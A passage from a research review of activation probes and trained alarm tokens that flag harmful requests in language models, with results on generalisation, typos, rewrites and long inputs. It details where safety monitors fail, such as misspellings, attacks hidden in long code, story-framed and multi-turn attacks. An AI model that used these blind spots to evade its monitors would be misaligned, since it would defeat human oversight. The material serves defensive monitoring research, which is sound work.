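which comes to 91 percent for the first set and 75 percent for the second. One keyword preserved only about 16 percent in either set. A single position can therefore hold much more than a topic word, and the model can act on what it holds. But the drop on instructions written by people shows that the compression depends partly on resemblance to the training data.

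These instructions were short, averaging about 20 to 26 tokens. *Long Context In-Context Compression by Getting to the Gist of Gisting* (2025) reports that the method breaks down on longer texts. On two reading tests it did little better than no text at all, even with one gist token for every token of text. The model could have simply copied the text into that many gist tokens, so the limit was what it had learned to do. Newer methods do better. In *LatentPress* (2026), a small trained network compresses long documents and conversations for an unchanged language model, which then answers questions about them at least as accurately as before.

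*A Silver Bullet or a Compromise for Full Attention?* (2024) tested gist tokens by hiding facts in long texts. Compression preserved facts that fitted the overall theme but tended to lose surprising ones. The models also had trouble repeating long passages exactly. These losses are especially relevant to harm because gist tokens might lose a surprising detail such as a dangerous step in an otherwise ordinary chemistry answer, though they would probably preserve the fact that the answer is about chemistry.

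### What the mask would do to an alarm token

Gist training shows that the red flag mask could work at least partly as intended, because a model can learn to pass information through a single token when later words can't attend to the earlier text. But Mu and colleagues trained on more than 100,000 different instructions, whereas all the harmful examples for the red flag came from one collection of requests. The red flag may also have to summarise a much longer text than a gist token does, since it can follow both a request and a large part of an answer.

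The mask also makes the first words after the alarm token depend on it most, because they have no other source of information about the earlier text, while later words can also use the text written since. The token's hidden state is therefore likely to hold what the model needs to finish the current sentence and stay on topic. *UniGist* (2025) describes a related problem in gist models, where most tokens attend mainly to nearby text and make little use of the compressed context.

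*Sentence-Anchored Gist Compression for Long-Context LLMs* (2025) places gist tokens after every sentence, and later sentences can attend to earlier ones only through these tokens. Using this design for alarm tokens would make it easier to study what they store, because the same token would appear in both harmful and harmless text, where experimenters could probe it.

They could also measure how much of the text it holds. In *Fix the Structural Bottleneck* (2026), researchers froze a compression model and trained a new, smaller network to reconstruct the original text from the compressed hidden states. They scored the result as

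H = 1 − NLL / log |V|

where NLL is the network's average loss per token and |V| is the number of entries in the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, log |V| is about 11.8. A network that ignored the hidden states but had learned to predict ordinary English with a loss of 4 would already score 0.66, so a high score means little without a comparison. For an alarm token, the natural comparison is a network that receives hidden states from unrelated texts.

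### What carries over to alarm tokens

The filler experiments show that a token with no meaning of its own can hold specific information that researchers can decode and the model uses. There is no obvious reason an alarm token couldn't do the same. But in each successful case, the information helped the model with its task. DeepSeek needed the atomic numbers to answer the question, and the gist models needed the instruction. Red flag training gives the model little use for knowing that the text is harmful, so the reset token is a better candidate for holding information about harm.

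Brauer and colleagues' transplants could be adapted to test whether an alarm token holds information about harm that the model uses. An experimenter would put the token in a harmful text and a harmless one on the same topic, then move the keys and values stored at the token from the harmful text to the harmless one. If the token holds such information, the model should become more likely to refuse or produce another alarm after the harmless text. Transplants between two harmful texts on different topics would show how much of the effect comes from the topic. The transplant may have no effect with the unmasked red flag, since the model has learned to ignore that token.

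Checking what an alarm token holds would be harder than checking what the dots held. The atomic number of tungsten is 74, so anyone can tell whether a decoded value is right. Harm has no correct value to check against, and a model may not represent it as a single thing, let alone one that matches a word in its vocabulary. Brauer and colleagues chose tasks with values they could name, and they warn that something like an intention to deceive would be harder to decode.

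An experimenter looking for harm therefore has to use labelled examples, and a probe's output can match a harm label through a shortcut. In the equation problems, by contrast, a decoded value could match the right number only if the model had worked it out.

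## How harm probes fare when the data change

A harm probe is useful only if it works on requests unlike those in its training data. Wang and colleagues found that their probes were more than 98 percent accurate on new prompts from the collections used in training but mostly failed on prompts from other collections.

The probes read the last token of each prompt in seven chat models. The researchers trained the probes on harmless prompts from Alpaca and harmful prompts from one of two collections, then tested them on three collections absent from training. The table gives the share of prompts that the probes flagged. An ideal probe would flag everything in HarmBench and AdvBench, which contain harmful requests, and nothing in Dolly, which contains harmless ones.

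| Model | Harmful training data | HarmBench | AdvBench | Dolly (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTailsEval | 29.0% | 41.7% | 14.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 7.5% | 15.2% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | BeaverTailsEval | 13.0% | 16.7% | 14.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 0.5% | 0.4% | 5.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | BeaverTailsEval | 16.5% | 21.7% | 20.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 0.0% | 1.2% | 10.2% |

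The probe that flagged 7.5 percent of HarmBench's harmful prompts had been 99.4 percent accurate on data similar to its training data. In four of the six rows, it flagged harmless Dolly prompts more often than HarmBench's harmful ones. So although a badly placed threshold alone could explain a low catch rate, moving it would probably not have fixed the probe.

### Harmless rewrites in a harmful pattern

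Since a simple word-count classifier did nearly as well on familiar data, the probes could have got their high scores from wording alone. To test this, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the dangerous words in harmful prompts with innocent ones while keeping the grammar and length the same, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread".

The rewrites are harmless, so every error on them is a false alarm. One Gemma probe was 8 percent accurate, so it flagged 92 percent of them as harmful. Across three models, four harmful collections and two harmless ones, the probes flagged between 63 and 92 percent of the rewrites.

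GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless rewrites to change their sentence patterns, and most of the false alarms disappeared. The table gives the share flagged by probes trained with Alpaca as the harmless set.

| Model | Source of the prompts | Same pattern | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | AdvBench | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | HarmBench | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 79.4% | 4.0% |
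| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | AdvBench | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | HarmBench | 63.5% | 0.0% |

This is strong evidence that the probes responded to phrasing. It would be stronger with the matching test on harmful prompts, because a probe that stopped flagging anything after a paraphrase would also do well on this test. The rewrites are also flawed because GPT-4o was told to choose substitutes that resembled the original words, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money". A language model that can interpret misspelled words might still take that phrase to mean money laundering.

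Alarming words caused errors too. The probes flagged 40 to 80 percent of the harmless prompts in *XSTest*, such as the one about killing a Python process.

### Is the probe or the hidden state to blame?

Wang and colleagues conclude that probes learn superficial patterns instead of the meaning of harm. That fairly describes these probes, but the models' hidden states could still contain information about harm.

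The choice of training data may have caused much of the failure. BeaverTailsEval and ForbiddenQuestions are mostly questions, while Alpaca is mostly instructions. A probe could separate them by labeling questions harmful and instructions harmless. It would then miss most of HarmBench and AdvBench, where harmful requests are usually phrased as instructions, even if the hidden states also contained a perfect signal of harm.

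Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it can't be complete. Dolly contains many questions, such as one about the difference between hardwood and softwood, yet the probes in the table flagged at most a fifth of the dataset. The probes may have learned something narrower, such as questions about sensitive subjects. Training on harmful and harmless examples of both sentence types would show how much the difference between the types mattered.

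Changing the layer didn't solve the problem. Probes on the first layer, after very little processing, were already 94 to 98 percent accurate on familiar data, so the two collections must be easy to tell apart. Probes on the first, middle and last layers all caught less than half of AdvBench. Probes on base models, which have had no safety training, gave similar results.

The models did far better than the probes when Wang and colleagues asked them whether a prompt was safe. Three models classified 96.5 to 100 percent of the prompts in Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench correctly. Llama 3.1 8B recognised 99.5 percent of HarmBench, while the probes on its hidden states caught at most 29 percent. The model can therefore work out that these requests are harmful, but it may do so only when asked, in which case a probe at the end of the plain prompt would read the hidden states too early. The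 researchers didn't report how the models classified the harmless rewrites, which were the harder test.

In a two-dimensional plot, the hidden states of harmful prompts overlap with those of their harmless rewrites. But the plot shows only the two directions in which hidden states vary most, and a signal of harm could lie along a direction with less variation. The results are therefore stronger evidence of a problem with these probes and their training data than of a lack of information about harm in the hidden states.

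### Training on many datasets

If narrow training data were the main problem, a probe trained on many collections should do better. Fomin trained probes on all but one of 18 collections and tested them on the one left out, using the same Llama 3.1 8B model as Wang and colleagues, which allows a rough comparison. The probes caught 90.8 percent of AdvBench and 42.8 percent of HarmBench when those collections were left out. Both figures are well above those of Wang and colleagues, although the classifiers and readout positions also differed.

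Part of the improvement came from training on a dataset similar to the test set. When Fomin left out both AdvBench and HarmBench, accuracy on the two fell from 71.1 to 44.6 percent. AUC was also still 8 to 16.5 points lower on left-out data than on familiar data.

Fomin looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits each hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each feature j, the retention score compares its weight in the full probe with its weight after a dataset is left out:

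r_j = min over i of ( w_j without dataset i / w_j )

If a feature's weight drops from 2.0 to 0.06 when one dataset is missing, its retention is 0.03, which suggests the feature was useful mainly for that dataset. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features in Llama, 14 had a retention below one half.

Removing those 14 features changed the average AUC on left-out datasets by only 0.1 points, so Fomin does not claim that they cause the gap. Dataset-specific features could still cause it, since the autoencoder has about 131,000 features and others could carry the same information.

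Another experiment removed the 16 directions that best identified which dataset a prompt came from. Accuracy on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, compared with 0.02 points when random directions were removed. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one collection of attacks hidden in emails and fell by 34.4 points on a collection of attacks on software agents. The directions that identify datasets seem to overlap with those that help detect attacks, since removing only irrelevant information should not have lowered accuracy.

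The best readout position also depended on the data. A probe at the token that closes the user's turn detected 42.8 percent of HarmBench and 71.4 percent of the email attacks. A probe at the final template token, four positions later, detected 65.0 percent of HarmBench and 29.1 percent of the email attacks. Both tokens are fixed and follow the whole prompt, so using a fixed token does not guarantee stable readings across datasets.

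### A few typing errors

A new dataset changes subject, style and source all at once. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) tested typing errors alone. A single wrong letter rotated the hidden state at the affected token by 43 to 56 degrees on average. About ten tokens later, the effect had shrunk to less than 15 percent of its original size.

They then added an average of 3.3 small errors to each malicious and harmless prompt, such as a wrong letter in the last word or a full stop in place of a question mark. In a separate check on a smaller set of prompts, models still understood the same request in about 95 percent of cases. The probe read the token that closes the user's turn in Llama 3.1 8B. With the threshold set to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts, the share of malicious prompts detected fell from 97.4 to 85.4 percent. The AUC fell only slightly, from 0.998 to 0.993.

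A more complex classifier at the same position lost just as much, but probes that combined every position in the prompt lost at most 0.5 points. This advantage depended on where the errors were. When the researchers put an error in every second word, the single-position probe lost 6.9 points, while a probe that averaged over all positions lost 16.8 points. Probes that weighted the positions unequally lost about 4 points.

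### From training data to real traffic

Developers often have to train a monitor on artificial examples because real misuse is rare. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect "high-stakes" conversations, where a mistake could have serious consequences. This category is broader than harmful intent, since a patient's question about medication can count. The researchers trained the probes on conversations written by GPT-4o and tested them on six other datasets, including medical notes and a collection of hostile prompts.

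The best probes had an average AUC above 0.91 on the unfamiliar data, much higher than Wang and colleagues' figures would suggest. The training data may explain some of the difference. GPT-4o's first training examples relied too much on particular words, so the researchers had it vary the topic, tone, length and language, and then removed examples whose labels could be guessed from a few words. But GPT-4o also labelled the test data, and the researchers dropped ambiguous cases, which probably made the test easier.

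At a 1 percent false-positive rate, the best probe caught 43 percent of high-stakes conversations, while the best language model the researchers tried as a monitor caught 55 percent. Single words could mislead the probe. It flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but not after the researchers deleted "emergency". It missed a prompt in favour of "responsible money laundering".

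Kramár and colleagues had to handle long inputs when they built probes for Gemini. They hid short requests for help with cyber attacks in prompts filled with code. The matching harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Monitor | Attacks missed in long inputs | Harmless long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe trained on short inputs | 87.9% | 0.0% |
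| Attention probe also trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Sliding-window probe trained on short inputs | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Probe using the highest score from each of 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Averaging the scores across a long text fails because harmless tokens far outnumber those in the attack. If 200 tokens score +10 and the other 899,800 score −1, the average is still about −1. Taking the highest score avoids this but gives a long harmless text many chances to trigger a false alarm. The sliding-window probe averages over ten tokens at a time and then takes the highest average, so it can detect a harmful passage without being triggered by a single odd token.

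The sliding-window probe improved results as much as training on long inputs did, without making training 22 times as expensive. But it still missed 26 percent of attacks that developed over several turns and 42 percent of those that another model had worked into a story. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad coverage needs varied training data as well as a better probe.

Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI later trained a probe on a larger dataset of more than a million labelled passages, some from real deployments. The probe updates its memory at every token. With the threshold set to flag at most 5 percent of harmless validation conversations, it caught 93.1 percent of harmful passages in the test set, compared with 72.7 percent for the language model Kimi K3. The test data came from the same kinds of sources as the training data. Deployment conversations were harder to classify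 than artificial ones.

With the same threshold, the probe flagged 5.4 percent of harmless test conversations, 5.7 percent of harmless security questions from an outside benchmark, and 0.56 percent of ordinary coding sessions. An operator who measured false alarms only on ordinary coding would underestimate how often the probe flags security engineers' harmless questions by a factor of about ten. On the outside benchmark, the probe caught 78.7 percent of harmful requests, and language models did better when few false alarms were allowed.

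Alfano and colleagues also replayed successful attacks on the company's model. The share of all attempts that succeeded without a flag fell from 8.27 to 0.56 percent. But the attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so the test doesn't show how well the probe would work against someone trying to evade it.

### One harm direction or many

A probe could also fail on new data if the model represents different kinds of harm along unrelated directions. A probe trained on weapons, for example, might not detect fraud. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained separate linear probes for 55 kinds of harm in Llama 3.1 8B. In nearly every layer, a single shared direction accounted for at least 95 percent of the combined squared size of the probes' weights.

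The 55 probes share a direction, which appears to be evidence for a general representation of harm, but they all used the same ten Alpaca prompts as harmless examples. The shared direction could therefore partly reflect whatever distinguishes the harmful collection from Alpaca. The probe for weapons gave some of its highest scores to words such as "Halifax" and "the".

The probes averaged 90 percent accuracy on familiar data. A detector that took the highest score from the 55 probes averaged 65 percent across layers when separating HarmBench prompts from school maths problems. That is poor for such an easy task, though the middle layers did better and each probe had only ten harmful prompts to learn from. Pushing the model's hidden states away from the shared direction cut the success rate of one class of attack from 94 to 50 percent, so the direction affects behaviour. It might do so by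 making refusals more likely.

Models also hold details about particular hazards. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) translated hidden states from three small Qwen models into words and found terms such as "phishing" while a model was refusing a request. Such a word may indicate only the topic, and the study didn't test a harm probe on new data. A model could easily have both a shared harm direction and separate information about each subject.

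### Remedies with measured support

Adding training examples from the setting where the monitor will run is one of the best-supported ways to improve a probe when the data change. McKenzie and colleagues found that 32 labelled conversations from a new setting clearly improved their probes, and that the probes beat a prompted Llama 3.3 70B when given more. Alfano and colleagues' results kept improving up to about a million labelled passages. Neither result shows that a probe will work in a setting nobody has sampled.

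For typing errors, changing the readout position worked better than changing the training data. David and colleagues retrained their probe on prompts with random errors, which raised detection on the misspelled test prompts from 85.4 to 93.8 percent. Adding about 30 fixed tokens after the prompt and reading the last one, where most of the disturbance from the errors had faded, raised detection to 98.7 percent.

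The added text also helped on held-out datasets, where detection at a 1 percent false-positive rate rose from 38.9 to 47.2 percent. The researchers reset the threshold for each new dataset, which an operator without labelled data couldn't do. David and Fomin got further gains in some models when the added text asked for a classification.

A probe that takes little compute can also pass uncertain cases to a language model. Kramár and colleagues sent about 8 percent of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash and got a lower error rate than with the probe or Gemini alone, though the margins of error were wide. McKenzie and colleagues sent only 40 percent of cases to a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B monitor and matched the performance of the monitor alone.

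Fomin tried seven standard methods for making a classifier less dependent on its training datasets, including reweighting the datasets and penalising features that reveal where a prompt came from. They had little effect, changing accuracy on left-out data by between −1.75 and +0.7 points.

Training on matched pairs is a plausible remedy, but the evidence for it is less direct. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes training a text-based safety classifier on pairs such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake" so that it wouldn't learn to react to the shared words. These pairs are almost the same as the rewrites that fooled Wang and colleagues' probes. The benchmark results are for the finished classifier, so they don't show how much the pairs contributed.

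None of these remedies removes the risk that optimising a model against a monitor will weaken the signal the monitor relies on.

### Predictions for a trained alarm token

None of these experiments trained an alarm token, but one used training data similar to the red flag's. Wang and colleagues trained a Llama probe on prompts from the same two collections, HarmBench and Alpaca, and it flagged 79 percent of the harmless rewrites. The red flag could make the same mistake, especially at the start of an answer, when the model has only the request to judge from. If the token tracks the content of the answer, the alarm probability should fall a few sentences into a bread recipe.

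Alarm training also adjusts the model's weights, which might help it use the information it holds about harm. McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned whole language models as monitors on the same data as their probes, and their results suggest that adjusting the weights doesn't always help. On unfamiliar datasets, the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B had a higher AUC than the probes, but the fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B did worse.

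An alarm token placed directly after a user's message would probably be sensitive to typing errors. The probe that lost 12 points was already reading a special token in that position. Changing a final question mark to a full stop turned the hidden state by 24.7 degrees at the punctuation mark and by 7.9 degrees, about a third as much, at the next token. An alarm token should be more stable if other fixed text separates it from the message.

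The red flag's probability held up over about 2,000 tokens, but a monitor that checks it at every position has more chances to raise a false alarm as a conversation gets longer. A threshold of one in a thousand may produce very different false-positive rates for programmers, novelists and security engineers, as Alfano and colleagues' threshold did for different kinds of traffic.

An experimenter could test these predictions by training the token on some datasets and keeping several others out of both the alarm training and any later probe training. The test should include harmless rewrites, harmful paraphrases and misspelled prompts, and compare the alarm's probability with a probe at the same position. If the probe stayed accurate and the probability didn't, the hidden state would contain a usable signal that the alarm's probability didn't reflect. It is also untested whether masking the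 earlier text, as in the red flag's optional training, would make the token's own hidden state more reliable on new data or tie it more closely to the topics in HarmBench.
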